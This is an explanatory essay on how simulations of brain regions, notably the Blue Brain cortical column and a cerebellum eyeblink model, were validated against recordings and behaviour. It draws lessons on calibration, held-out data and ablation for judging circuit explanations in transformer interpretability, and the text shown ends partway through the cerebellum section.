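# How simulations of parts of a brain were validated, and what this implies for judging interpretability claims

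## Brain simulations, circuit explanations and the ways to test them

A brain model is a computer simulation of part of a nervous system, meant to behave as that part does. Neuroscientists have built models of small patches of cortex, of the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement) and of the pathway that carries sound from the ear. Circuit explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, a younger field whose researchers try to work out what computations trained neural networks perform. A circuit explanation is the claim that a named subset of a network's components and connections produces a given behaviour of that network, called the target network. Both are claims that a particular arrangement of parts produces what an observer can measure from outside. Whoever makes such a claim has to find evidence for that arrangement over others that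 might have produced the same thing.

### The parts of a brain model

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it makes other neurons more or less likely to spike. A brain model has equations for each neuron and a strength for each synapse, and a computer uses them to calculate the activity of the whole system in small time steps.

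Modellers disagree about how much of a neuron their equations should describe. Gerstner and Naud (2009), in *How Good are Neuron Models?*, describe two traditions. Detailed biophysical models, in the style Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley proposed in 1952, include the ion channels along the cell's branches. These channels are pores in the cell membrane that produce a spike by opening and closing. Integrate-and-fire models leave out the channels and simply add up the cell's inputs. When the total crosses a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets.

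Some of the numbers in a brain model come from measurement. Anatomists can trace which neurons connect to which. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. But the electron microscopes used to make such maps capture very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a cell fires. Modellers treat the numbers they can't measure as free parameters, which they set by fitting.

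Calibration means adjusting a model's free parameters until it reproduces chosen data. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, which presents 170 single-cell models, illustrates the procedure. The free parameters include the densities of the ion channels. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate settings, searches for values that make the model respond as the recorded neuron did. According to the paper, the settings it reports are not necessarily the only good ones, because different combinations of channels can produce similar firing.

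### The parts of a circuit explanation

The target networks discussed most often are transformers, the design behind current language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how they process text. The network first converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, its embedding. These numbers enter the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a passage and "Aunt" appears again later, one kind of head can copy "Sally" forward from the earlier occurrence. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which sit between the attention layers, further process the information at each position. Finally, the network converts the total into logits, one score for each possible next token.

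A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given input. Researchers can read every activation in a target network, change any of them and run the network again. Neuroscientists have far less access to brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any organism's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The weights inside the circuit come unchanged from the target network, so there are no synapse strengths to tune. But researchers still choose which components to include, and picking a subset because it scores well is also a kind of fitting. GPT-2 small, the language model in that paper,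 has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Each of the 144 heads can be in the circuit or out of it, which allows about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets even before anyone chooses among the connections.

### Calibration, held-out data and ablation in numbers

Suppose that an experimenter injects a current into a neuron and counts spikes. (The numbers are invented.) Currents of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units produce 11, 19, 32 and 38 spikes per second. Two modellers calibrate on these four measurements. One uses a straight line, which has two free parameters, and gets

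rate = 1.5 + 9.4 × current.

The other uses a cubic curve, which has four, and gets

rate = 20 − 21.5 × current + 14.5 × current² − 2 × current³.

The experimenter then tries currents of 5 and 6, which neither modeller has seen.

| Current | Use of the measurement | Neuron | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calibration | 11 | 10.9 | 11 |
| 2 | calibration | 19 | 20.3 | 19 |
| 3 | calibration | 32 | 29.7 | 32 |
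| 4 | calibration | 38 | 39.1 | 38 |
| 5 | held out | 51 | 48.5 | 25 |
| 6 | held out | 59 | 57.9 | −19 |

The cubic fits the calibration data exactly, while the line has small errors. On the last two measurements, which are new, the line's predictions stay within three spikes per second of the true rate. The cubic predicts half the true rate for the first and an impossible negative rate for the second. These two measurements are held-out data, meaning that nobody used them to build, fit or choose the model under test.

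Held-out data are a weak test when they closely resemble the calibration data. If the experimenter had held out a current of 2.5 instead, the line would have predicted 25.0 spikes per second and the cubic 25.6, and the bad model would have looked as good as the other. The same limit applies to tests of circuits, where the data are prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score circuits on 100 prompts, check them on another 100, and use separate prompts for the programs that find the circuits. This guards against a circuit that only suits the prompts used to pick it, but it cannot show what happens on other kinds of text.

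Ablation means removing or overwriting the activity of a component to see what depends on it. Suppose the 4 units of current in the example reach the neuron through two inputs, 3 units through A and 1 through B. With B silenced, the neuron receives 3 units and its rate falls from 38 to 32. With A silenced, it receives 1 unit and fires at 11, so it evidently depends more on A. Now suppose B carries the same 1 unit in every trial. If the experimenter overwrites B with its average instead of silencing it, the rate stays at 38. The proposal that A alone accounts for the response therefore scores 84 per cent (32 spikes out of 38) when B is silenced and 100 per cent when B is overwritten with its average.

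Interpretability researchers face this choice all the time. Wang and colleagues object to setting activations to zero because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average. They instead replace activations with their averages over a chosen set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies between those inputs. A third option, resampling, replaces an activation with one that the network produced on a different prompt. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, evaluates each circuit in six ways because a single faithfulness score can change with the ablation method, enough to reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

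### Four kinds of evidence

Builders of brain models rely on three criteria. The first, response statistics, is whether summary properties of the simulated activity, such as firing rates, response delays and correlations between cells, agree with recordings. The second, behavioural match, is whether the model as a whole behaves like the animal in the same task. The third, prediction of held-out data, is whether the model agrees with measurements that its builders did not use to make or choose it.

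Researchers score circuit explanations mainly on faithfulness, which is how well the circuit reproduces the target network's output when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues also require completeness, meaning that the circuit includes everything the network uses for the behaviour, and minimality, meaning that it has no parts the behaviour does not need.

Each of the criteria for brain simulations involves several tests. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, a paper on validating models against recorded activity, recommends using several statistics together, from the firing rates of single cells to patterns of spikes across many, because each reflects only one aspect of what a network does. For example, a model can have the right average firing rate but the wrong timing. A model that matches one kind of data may also fail to match another. According to *T2N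 as a new tool for robust electrophysiological modeling*, most published neuron models behave poorly outside their original scope, partly because their makers fitted them to too few target measurements.

Modellers of single neurons have gone furthest in making prediction a shared test. Before they had a common competition, every modeller used a preferred performance measure on a private data set. *Quantitative Single-Neuron Modeling* describes the competition's 2009 round, in which entrants knew the input to each neuron but saw its output for only part of the data. Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues (2008) report on the first two rounds. The best predictions came from models that combined integrate-and-fire features with one extra variable, such as a threshold that shifts over time. This result is slightly awkward for anyone who wants to treat accurate prediction as proof that a model has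 the right mechanism, because these models contain no detailed account of the ion channels that produce the spikes.

Whole-brain modelling has no equally settled procedure for testing models. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the main problems of their field. They want models to be tested on behaviour in a simulated or robotic body and on responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on predicting activity.

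### Kurzweil's two examples

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the claim that scientists had already simulated whole regions of the brain to a wide public. The *New York Times* praised the book, and it appeared on several lists of the year's best books. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil argued that fast hardware would not produce human-level intelligence without the right software. He expected that software to come from understanding the brain, and offered working models of brain regions as evidence that this understanding was already good and growing quickly.

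Two of the models matter most here. Lloyd Watts, an engineer and neuroscientist, had written software that imitated how a series of regions, from the inner ear inwards, process sound. It ran in real time and could pick one speaker out of background noise. Kurzweil wrote that it matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing. He had made much the same claim in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), where he wrote that the model and people produced "very similar" results on the same listening tests. The other model, a simulation of the cerebellum from the University of Texas, learned to respond to a tone roughly as people and animals learn to blink at one.

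Kurzweil described both as works in progress and said the cerebellum simulation gave a reasonable match "after tuning a variety of parameters". The tuning deserves more attention than the book gives it. If the same experiments were used for the tuning and the comparison, the match was a calibration result, like the cubic's perfect fit to its first four points. If the comparison used different experiments, the match was much stronger evidence for the simulation.

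### What a wrong mechanism would have scored

The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit to data is not enough reason to believe a theory with free parameters. A reader also needs to know how much the theory rules out, how variable the data are, and whether other plausible results would have contradicted it. Their argument concerns psychological theories, but it also applies to brain models and to circuits selected from a very large number of candidates. For any of these tests, the main question is what the test would have shown if the proposed mechanism were wrong.

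The cubic would have fit its calibration data perfectly whatever the four spike rates were, because a cubic has four free parameters and can pass through any four points at different currents. The fit would still be perfect if the spike rates were shuffled among the currents.

One way to judge a test result is to compare it with a null baseline, which is the score a random or deliberately meaningless model gets on the same test. The cubic can serve as the meaningless model because it predicts negative spike rates. It has zero error on the calibration data, so zero error there is not evidence that a model is right. At a current of 6, the cubic misses by 78 spikes per second and the line by only about one, so the line's small error there is some evidence in its favor.

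Ruling out a rival explanation is harder when the rival is a sensible mechanism. Neuroscientists use the term underdetermination when several different mechanisms fit the available evidence equally well, as the combinations of ion channels did. Fan and Markram (2019), in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, ask whether several models that fit the data can all explain brain function. They work at the Blue Brain Project, which simulated a column of rat cortex. To address the problem, they propose rebuilding the brain in detail from its cells and molecules instead of fitting simplified models. This detail helps where it has been measured, but elsewhere it adds free parameters.

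Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it, and an emulation if it matches them by implementing the same causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. More pages from the same diary would not expose this problem. Likewise, more recordings of the same kind will not distinguish two brain mechanisms that predict the same spikes. The experimenter has to change something, for example by silencing a cell type that only one of the mechanisms needs.

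## The Blue Brain cortical column and the match to recorded activity

In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss university EPFL, published a simulation of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of rat cortex. Markram, Muller and colleagues reported in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015) that it reproduced recordings from brain slices and living animals "without parameter tuning". Kurzweil's cerebellum simulation had matched animal learning only after tuning, so a match without tuning would be better evidence. Whether the Blue Brain simulation matched the recordings without tuning depends on which of its settings count as parameters.

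### Building the column from sparse data

The model represents a piece of somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch, in two-week-old rats. Researchers recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of this tissue. Stains showed the shapes of 2,052 of them clearly enough for experts to sort them into 55 types, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. The team also sorted cells into 11 electrical types by how they fire when injected with current. Combining shape and firing pattern gave 207 kinds of neuron.

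Software then placed about 31,000 copies and variants of the traced neurons in a hexagonal prism as deep as the cortex. It matched the cell density in each of the cortex's six layers, which are numbered from the surface down. The builders counted the cells themselves because published densities differed by a factor of two and were too low to account for the number of synapses.

Nobody had a full map of which of these neurons connect to which, so the software began by marking the roughly 638 million places where an axon (a cell's output fibre) came close enough to a dendrite (a branch that receives input) to form a synapse. It then deleted most of them, leaving about 37 million, so that the spacing of synapses along the axons and the number of synapses between connected cells agreed with measurements. Nobody had measured the strength of most of the 1,941 types of connection either, so the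 builders used the average for a broader class, such as all connections from excitatory neurons (which make other cells more likely to spike) to inhibitory neurons (which make them less likely to).

These 37 million synapses are only about a fifth of those the column's dendrites should carry. In a rat, the rest bring input from elsewhere in the brain. The builders replaced that input with a steady current injected into each cell body. The current depolarises the cell, moving its voltage towards the threshold for a spike.

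### Checks on cells, synapses and slices

The builders checked the model at each stage of construction. The table gives some of the main results, where r is a correlation and 1 is a perfect match.

| Level | What the builders compared the model with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types | Stains for seven marker molecules at different depths | r = 0.65 |
| Single cells | Responses to stimuli outside the fitting set | About 40% of candidate cell models accepted |
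| Number of synapses | A separate count by electron microscopy | 184 million in the model, 182 million in the tissue |
| Synapse strength, fitted connections | The responses that set the strengths | r = 0.9 |
| Synapse strength, ten other connection types | Published responses outside the fitting set | r = 0.6 |
| Network | New recordings from slices | Bursts at high calcium, irregular activity at low calcium, in both |

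Some of these results show much more than others. The single-cell stimuli were new to the fitting program, but the builders then used them to discard the cell models that failed, so the surviving models' good performance on those stimuli is partly a result of selection. The synapse count agrees very closely, but the model's total depends on an assumed density of 1.1 synapses per micrometre of dendrite, and it would have been about the same if the software had connected the wrong cells.

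The correlation for synapse strength was 0.9 for connections used to calibrate the model and 0.6 for connections that were not, which is the usual gap between calibration and prediction. When the builders first used published strengths, the simulated responses were too small. They suspected that laboratories had underestimated the strengths, because an electrode at the cell body has poor control over the voltage far out on the branches. They raised the excitatory strengths about threefold and the inhibitory ones about twofold, until the responses matched. Other studies had suggested errors of a similar size, so the correction was reasonable, but the correlation of 0.9 mainly shows that it worked.

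The slice experiment is the best of these tests because the recordings came after the prediction. Laboratories usually bathe slices in fluid with 2 millimolar (mM) calcium, well above the level in a living brain. At that level, a virtual slice of about 140,000 neurons produced bursts roughly once a second, as real slices do. When the builders lowered the calcium to 1 mM, the firing became irregular. They then recorded from real slices at high and low calcium and saw the same change. Calcium outside the cells affects how reliably synapses release their transmitter, and in the model a lower level weakened excitation more than inhibition. Many other networks would probably also stop bursting if their excitatory synapses weakened, so the result is better evidence for the model's account of calcium than for its detailed wiring.

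### Three comparisons with living animals

Markram and colleagues used what they called a "zero tweak" strategy to compare the model with living animals. They picked recent studies whose stimuli and analysis they could imitate, and did not change the model to fit the published results.

Reyes-Puerta and colleagues had recorded from the barrel cortex of anaesthetised adult rats while bending a single whisker. The barrel cortex is the part of somatosensory cortex that serves the whiskers. The builders imitated the stimulus with a single pulse in 60 fibres from the thalamus, the structure that relays sensory signals to the cortex. As in the rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, inhibitory cells generally responded first, and different types of cell responded differently. But OFF responses, in which a cell reduces its firing after the stimulus, were less common in the simulation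 than in the rats.

A second comparison concerned the order of spikes. Luczak and colleagues had found that trios of layer 5 neurons tend to spike in a fixed sequence, with precise intervals, just after the cortex enters an UP state, a period of raised activity that alternates with quiet DOWN states. The simulated column also produced repeating triplets of spikes, and more of them than two null baselines, one with spikes shuffled between neurons and the other in time.

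However, the column does not produce UP and DOWN states. Luczak and colleagues had studied spontaneous activity, whereas Markram and colleagues had to set off the triplets with pulses from the thalamus. A shared pulse makes triplets easier to get, because if each neuron has its own typical delay after the pulse, any three of them will tend to fire in the same order. Markram and colleagues report that they could predict the triplets from these delays.

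The third comparison used Okun and colleagues' distinction between choristers, neurons whose spikes closely follow the activity of the whole population, and soloists, whose spikes follow it less than chance would predict. In 800 seconds of simulated activity, the model contained both, though somewhat too many choristers. Because the builders could identify every cell, they could also predict that soloists would mostly be inhibitory neurons and choristers mostly pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type in the cortex. The original recordings had not shown this.

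Markram and colleagues describe the agreement between the simulated activity and animal recordings as qualitative, so it is hard to say how large a mismatch they would have counted as a failure.

### Calcium and depolarisation as free settings

The phrase "without parameter tuning" is accurate for the cell densities, the wiring and the synapse strengths, which the builders didn't change during these comparisons. It doesn't cover the calcium level and the amount of injected current, which together determine whether the network is synchronous, with most cells firing in shared bursts, or asynchronous, with cells firing more independently. The builders ran all the animal comparisons close to the transition between these two states.

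The triplets appeared at 1.25 mM calcium but not at 1.0 mM. When the builders moved the network further to the asynchronous side, the soloists and choristers also disappeared. Markram and colleagues give 0.9 to 1.1 mM as the reported range for living brains, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 mM as an animal passes from waking to sleep. So the model had triplets at a level that the cited measurements associate with falling asleep, but lost them in the middle of the ordinary range.

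The transition was also narrow, and its position varied from 1.23 to 1.31 mM across versions of the column based on five different rats. Markram and colleagues say that they used one arbitrarily chosen version of the average column for every comparison, but according to the legend for the soloist results, those came from a version based on a single rat, at 1.27 mM.

The builders treat the dependence on the transition as a finding. They propose that the living cortex stays near this point, and that influences other than calcium, such as the chemicals that regulate arousal, could bring it there. That may be right, but the same results would also appear if the builders had looked for the conditions under which the model resembled an animal. The match deserves to be taken more seriously than ordinary fitting mainly because a small range of conditions had to work for several unrelated experiments,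 and two settings leave little room to fit them all.

### The larger model of 2026

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor about 140 times as large, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. The model covers all of the rat's somatosensory cortex except the barrel cortex. Most of the experiments used only a central column and the six around it, about 210,000 neurons in total.

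To limit their own tuning, the builders made it a rule that once they had set a parameter at one level, they could not change it to improve the results at a higher one. For example, they set the strength of a synapse from the response of a single receiving cell, and then had to leave it alone even if the whole network behaved badly. The rule matters because a modeller who could adjust every synapse could make the network do almost anything. They did not follow the rule perfectly, since they took account of firing rates from a later stage when they chose the strength of one connection from the thalamus to layer 5.

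According to Isbister and colleagues, this leaves ten free parameters at the level of network activity, all concerned with input from outside the model. Nine set the strength of that input, one for each layer's excitatory cells and one for its inhibitory cells. (Layer 1 has only inhibitory cells, and layers 2 and 3 count as one.) The tenth sets how noisy the input is. The count excludes the calcium level and the share of thalamic fibres that a stimulus activates, which the builders also varied.

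The network needs the outside input to do anything at all, and the first simulations produced no activity. In the seven-column piece the missing synapses outnumber the modelled ones by about seven to one. To replace them, the builders gave each cell body a fluctuating conductance, which acts more like a real synapse than a fixed current does because its effect depends on the cell's voltage. The conductance g changes over time according to

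dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D · χ(t).

The first term pulls g back towards its average, g₀, at a speed set by the time constant τ. The second adds random noise χ(t), and D controls its size. Each neuron receives independent noise. The conductance fills in for absent cells, much as an average activation fills in for an ablated part of a transformer.

The builders derived the input strengths from firing rates recorded in animals. They first disconnected the neurons from one another and measured how much input each population needed to reach a given rate. Then they switched the connections on, measured how far the rates moved, and corrected the input. This correction took five rounds of ten short simulations each.

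They did not aim at the recorded rates themselves, because electrodes outside the cells tend to pick up the most active neurons and so exaggerate the average. The target was

target rate = P × recorded rate,

with the same fraction P for all nine populations and ten values of P from 0.1 to 1. If a population fired at 3 spikes per second in the recordings, for example, a P of 0.3 would give it a target of 0.9.

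Isbister and colleagues adjusted the input to their model until the firing rates in each layer agreed with recordings. They list this agreement among their validations, but it is a calibration result. The input strengths provide better evidence. The populations that needed the most input were also those with the most missing synapses, according to an estimate not used in the fitting. This suggests that the injected conductance represents input from the missing synapses and isn't merely a correction for faults elsewhere in the model.

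The new model also ran at lower calcium. Isbister and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0 to 1.1 mM for the living brain and used 1.05 to 1.1 mM, whereas the 2015 comparisons had needed about 1.25 mM. The synapse models also changed between the two versions. A synapse can now release several packets of transmitter at once, its settings draw on more data, and noisy conductance has replaced the steady current. The same calcium level therefore need not put the two models in the same state, so the lower calcium in the new model doesn't show that the earlier matches depended on an unrealistic level. The five animal and slice experiments that Isbister and colleagues imitated do not include the triplets or the soloists, so they don't show whether those patterns would appear in the new model at 1.05 mM.

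### Two experiments for calibration and three for testing

The builders used two of the five experiments to find settings that gave realistic responses. Experimenters had bent a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat in the first, and awake mice had touched an object with their whiskers in the second. For the rat experiment, the builders ran 72 combinations of calcium level, noise, target fraction P and share of thalamic fibres activated, and 21 of them gave realistic responses.

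Each population's response passed if it began no more than 10 milliseconds later than in the animal, fell to half its height no more than 10 milliseconds late and to a quarter no more than 40 milliseconds late, and did not rise much again afterwards. These limits are fairly loose for responses that mostly start within 20 milliseconds of the stimulus, and they do not penalize early responses. Many simulated responses matched the animal's more closely than the limits required, but inhibitory cells in layer 4 still reacted too slowly.

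The 21 successes lay together in one region of the settings, with low calcium, low firing rates and relatively strong noise. This is more encouraging than 21 scattered successes. Isbister and colleagues also predict from this that real neurons fire at about 10 to 50 per cent of the rates estimated from electrodes outside the cells. Olshausen and Field had earlier estimated 10 to 30 per cent. The pass rate has no null baseline. If a network with scrambled connections also passed at 21 of the 72 settings, the result would be no evidence about the wiring.

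For the remaining three experiments, the builders fixed calcium at 1.05 mM and P at 0.3, and did not change the noise setting. One experiment had used optogenetics, in which light switches genetically altered neurons on or off. The experimenters had silenced excitatory cells in layer 4 of mice while holding a whisker to one side, and found that pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 responded less strongly. The builders silenced 95 per cent of the corresponding cells in the model, using a current just strong enough to produce the voltage drop seen in the mice. The model's response in layers 2 and 3 also fell.

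They then left the layer 4 cells active and removed only their direct connections to excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3. Experimenters cannot yet do this in an animal. The result was almost the same, which suggests that layer 4 drives the upper layers directly rather than through inhibitory cells.

Silencing neurons can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same spikes, but this result was not a very strong test. Layer 4 excites the layers above it in any conventional model of the cortex, so silencing it would reduce the response in most of them. A wrong model would be less likely to reproduce the size and time course of the reduction.

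In the next experiment, on the visual cortex, researchers had shown mice moving stripes at different contrasts while using light to activate one kind of inhibitory neuron. These kinds are named after marker proteins, and two common ones are PV+ and Sst+ cells. The simulated cortex has no visual input, so the builders fed the stripes in as waves of activity across the thalamic fibres. They first ran 45 simulations to find input settings that gave responses broadly like the published ones. With those settings, 228 pyramidal cells and 259 PV+ cells in one column responded reliably to contrast. Activating the PV+ cells weakened the pyramidal cells' responses, as it had in the mice.

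No Sst+ cell in the model had reliable contrast tuning, whereas the original study found some that did. Adjusting the synapses onto Sst+ cells might well have removed this failure. The builders left the synapses as they were and reported the failure, which makes their successes under the same settings easier to believe.

The last experiment, originally done in slices, measured how well different inhibitory cells pick up a signal carried either by the firing rate of pyramidal cells or by the timing of their spikes. In the slices, stimulating ten pyramidal cells was enough to produce a readable signal. In the model, stimulating ten produced almost no signal, and the builders increased the number to a thousand. They had expected to need more cells because synapses are less reliable at the calcium levels of a living brain and the background activity is noisier. That explanation is plausible,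 but it means the slice data could hardly have contradicted the model. The larger number is best read as a prediction that still has to be tested in a living animal.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' reports on *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* and the authors' replies. One reviewer praised the scale of the work and the direct comparisons with experiments, but thought that many of the comparisons hid too much because they used heavily processed and normalised measures where readers would want to see the spikes and firing rates themselves. Normalising each response to its own peak, for example, hides any error in its size. The authors added plots of individual spikes, distributions of firing rates and several videos. The reviewer welcomed these but said that still scaling most of the new videos and plots to their maximum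 "sort of defeats the purpose".

The same reviewer asked why a model of the cortex outside the whisker region should rely on whisker data for its tests. The authors agreed this was a weakness, but said they knew of no similar recordings from the regions they had modelled, and that the barrel cortex is a well-studied example of how the cortex handles simple stimuli. Their reply justifies using the whisker tests to check general features, such as the order in which the layers respond, but not features that might be particular to the hind limb or the forelimb.

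Another complaint was that the simulated cortex receives pulses and patterns, but is never used to simulate an animal performing a task or perceiving a realistic touch. The authors replied that their main aim was to publish a well-characterised model for others to use, and listed several later studies that had already used it. This is a fair account of the paper's purpose, but the model still has almost no match to behaviour, so its validation has to rest mostly on response statistics.

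The reviewer also disputed the claim that one set of parameters reproduces many experiments, because the builders had varied the target fraction P and other settings. The builders replied that P represents an unknown bias in the recordings and that the three later experiments all used a single setting. But when they simulated all 4.2 million neurons of the full model at that setting, with P at 0.3, the network fell into bursts that resemble epileptic activity. It was stable only with P at 0.25 or below. The builders interpret this as a prediction about how fast the real cortex can fire. The bursts could equally come from a fault in the long-range connections, which the smaller piece did not include.

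A second reviewer questioned the model's use of independent random input for every cell, because signals that reach the cortex from other regions are usually correlated. The authors agreed and expected that correlated input would make the spontaneous activity more correlated too. In the whisker results, the settings that passed were those with relatively strong noise and weakly correlated activity, so some of the lifelike irregularity may have come from the injected noise and not from the modelled circuit.

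This reviewer also asked whether the model would reproduce a paradoxical effect seen in animals, in which activating PV+ cells with light sometimes makes them fire less. It did, for PV+ cells in layer 6 when the stripes had high contrast. The agreement is only partial, because the animals had shown the effect without any such stimulus. But the builders had finished the model before anyone suggested the comparison, so they cannot have shaped it to produce the effect, as they could have for most of their other results.

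After the revision, the first reviewer wrote that the limitations mostly remained but that the paper now described them much better, and called it a step forward.

### A simpler model with the same firing rates

Before the larger model appeared, *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021) argued more broadly that lifelike network states do not validate a simulation. Large simulations with very different levels of biological detail had already produced patterns similar to the sparse firing and travelling waves of living cortex. Blue Brain researchers had been encouraged to see these patterns in their virtual tissue. Frégnac also points out that most of the model's data came from brain slices and that nothing connected the model to perception or behaviour.

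Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed an imitation game for brain models, in which a trained observer looks at recordings and tries to tell which came from a brain and which from a computer. Under their proposal, a modeller should add a mechanism only if the observer could detect the difference it makes. By this standard, Frégnac reports, much of the column's fine detail is probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions. Some of the settings that control how excitable the network is come from simple formulas for transmitter release, which a much simpler model could also include. Frégnac adds that the game is limited if the observer sees only spikes, because different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes.

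Potjans and Diesmann had already published a simpler model of this kind in 2014. It represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The neurons are integrate-and-fire units with no branches or ion channels. They form eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory for each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. *neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as a widely used benchmark for simulation hardware.

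According to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, the only structure in the model's wiring is the probability that a cell in one population connects to a cell in another. The software picks the cells at random within those probabilities. Independent random spikes replace input from the rest of the brain. *Fast Simulations of Highly-Connected Spiking Cortical Models Using GPUs* explains that the anatomical and physiological data behind the model come mainly from the visual cortex of cats and the somatosensory cortex of rats.

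Yet *NNMT*, which presents software for analysing such networks, reports that the model's populations fire at realistic rates. Romaro, Najman and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of the Potjans-Diesmann cortical microcircuit model in NetPyNE/NEURON with rescaling option*, add that the synchrony and irregularity of its spiking are similar to those in experiments.

Realistic firing rates are therefore not evidence for the Blue Brain model's dendrites, ion channels or 207 kinds of neuron, since a model without any of them has realistic rates too. The detail could still be correct, and the checks on single cells and synapses give some reason to think much of it is. But finding out whether it matters for the network requires a test on which the two models give different results.

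Silencing layer 4 may not be such a test. The Potjans–Diesmann model also has connections from layer 4 to layer 2/3, and the excitatory ones are twice as strong as the model's other excitatory connections between cells. If someone silenced layer 4 in that model and the upper layers responded less, the experiment would support the broad plan of connections between layers but provide little evidence about finer details.

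Comparisons between kinds of inhibitory cell are more promising, because the simpler model has only one kind in each layer and makes no separate predictions for PV+ and Sst+ cells. For the same reason, only the more detailed model could have failed to reproduce contrast tuning in Sst+ cells. This failure is useful because it shows that some of the added detail leads to predictions that an experiment can contradict.

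In another example, Isbister and colleagues rewired their model to follow a newer map of mouse cortex, in which each kind of inhibitory cell connects preferentially to particular targets. After they recalibrated the outside input, the rewired model could reach the same target firing rates as the original, but its responses to a whisker stimulus became much stronger in layers 2 and 3, slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and slower in every layer. Recordings of these responses could therefore help to decide between two wiring diagrams that firing rates alone would not distinguish.

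## The Texas cerebellum simulation and the match to learned behaviour

Unlike the Blue Brain column, the University of Texas cerebellum simulation that Kurzweil cited performs a task, learning to close an imaginary eyelid at the right moment after a tone. Michael Mauk's laboratory has developed it since 1994, and Javier Medina, Mauk and colleagues published an influential version in 2000. Its builders have compared it with rabbits that learned the same task.

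### Why a blink suits the test

In eyeblink conditioning, an experimenter plays a tone to an animal and then delivers a puff of air to the eye or a brief electrical stimulus beside it. At first the animal blinks only in response to the puff. After many pairings it starts to close its eye during the tone, before the puff arrives. It also learns the timing, closing the eye later if the puff comes 750 milliseconds after the tone starts than if it comes after 250. Animals can learn delays from roughly a tenth of a second to two seconds.

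Li, Hausknecht and colleagues (2012), in *Using a million cell simulation of the cerebellum*, explain why this task is convenient for modellers. The tone reaches the cerebellum along mossy fibres and the puff along climbing fibres. Experimenters have shown that activity in each set of fibres is necessary and sufficient to carry its stimulus. The command for the learned blink leaves through a small group of cells called the anterior interpositus nucleus. A modeller can therefore feed in the tone and puff through the mossy and climbing fibres and read the blink from the nucleus, whereas the builders of the cortical column model had to invent a substitute for most of its input.

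A simulation can also be tested against how the animal loses and relearns the blink. If the tone keeps coming without the puff, the learned blink fades, which is called extinction. If the puff then returns, the animal relearns faster than it learned the first time, which is called savings. In *Cerebellar function*, Mauk, Medina and colleagues (2000) treat conditioning as one case of a more general job. They think the cerebellum uses sensory information to adjust movements in advance by learning what to change at particular moments.

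### How the simulation times a blink

The simulation published in 2000 has 12,000 granule cells, the small neurons that make up about half of all the neurons in a human brain. Its neurons are integrate-and-fire units without branches. The modellers adjusted each type of neuron to match its published physiology and connected the types in proportions as close to the measured ones as the small network allowed.

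The tone raises the firing rate of a small set of mossy fibres. Some of them fire steadily throughout the tone, so they carry little information about elapsed time. The granule cells that receive this input excite Golgi cells, which inhibit granule cells in return. This loop keeps the pattern of activity changing, so different granule cells are active at different times during the tone.

The output fibres of the granule cells, called parallel fibres, excite the Purkinje cells. Leaving aside inhibition, the excitation of a Purkinje cell *t* milliseconds after the tone begins is roughly

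E(t) = Σ wᵢ · gᵢ(t),

where gᵢ(t) is the activity of granule cell *i* at that moment and wᵢ is the strength of its synapse. Learning changes the strengths. A synapse that is active around the time a climbing fibre fires becomes weaker (long-term depression), and one that is active without a climbing fibre signal becomes stronger (long-term potentiation).

Suppose one group of granule cells is active for the first 200 milliseconds of the tone, another for the next 200, and a third from 400 to 600. The puff comes at 500 milliseconds. Only the third group is active when the climbing fibre fires, so only its synapses weaken. The next time the tone sounds, the Purkinje cell receives strong excitation for 400 milliseconds and then much less.

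Purkinje cells fire continuously and inhibit the nucleus. When their excitation drops, they pause, the nucleus fires, and the eyelid closes shortly before the puff. The strengthened synapses keep the Purkinje cells firing early in the tone, which prevents the eyelid from closing too soon.

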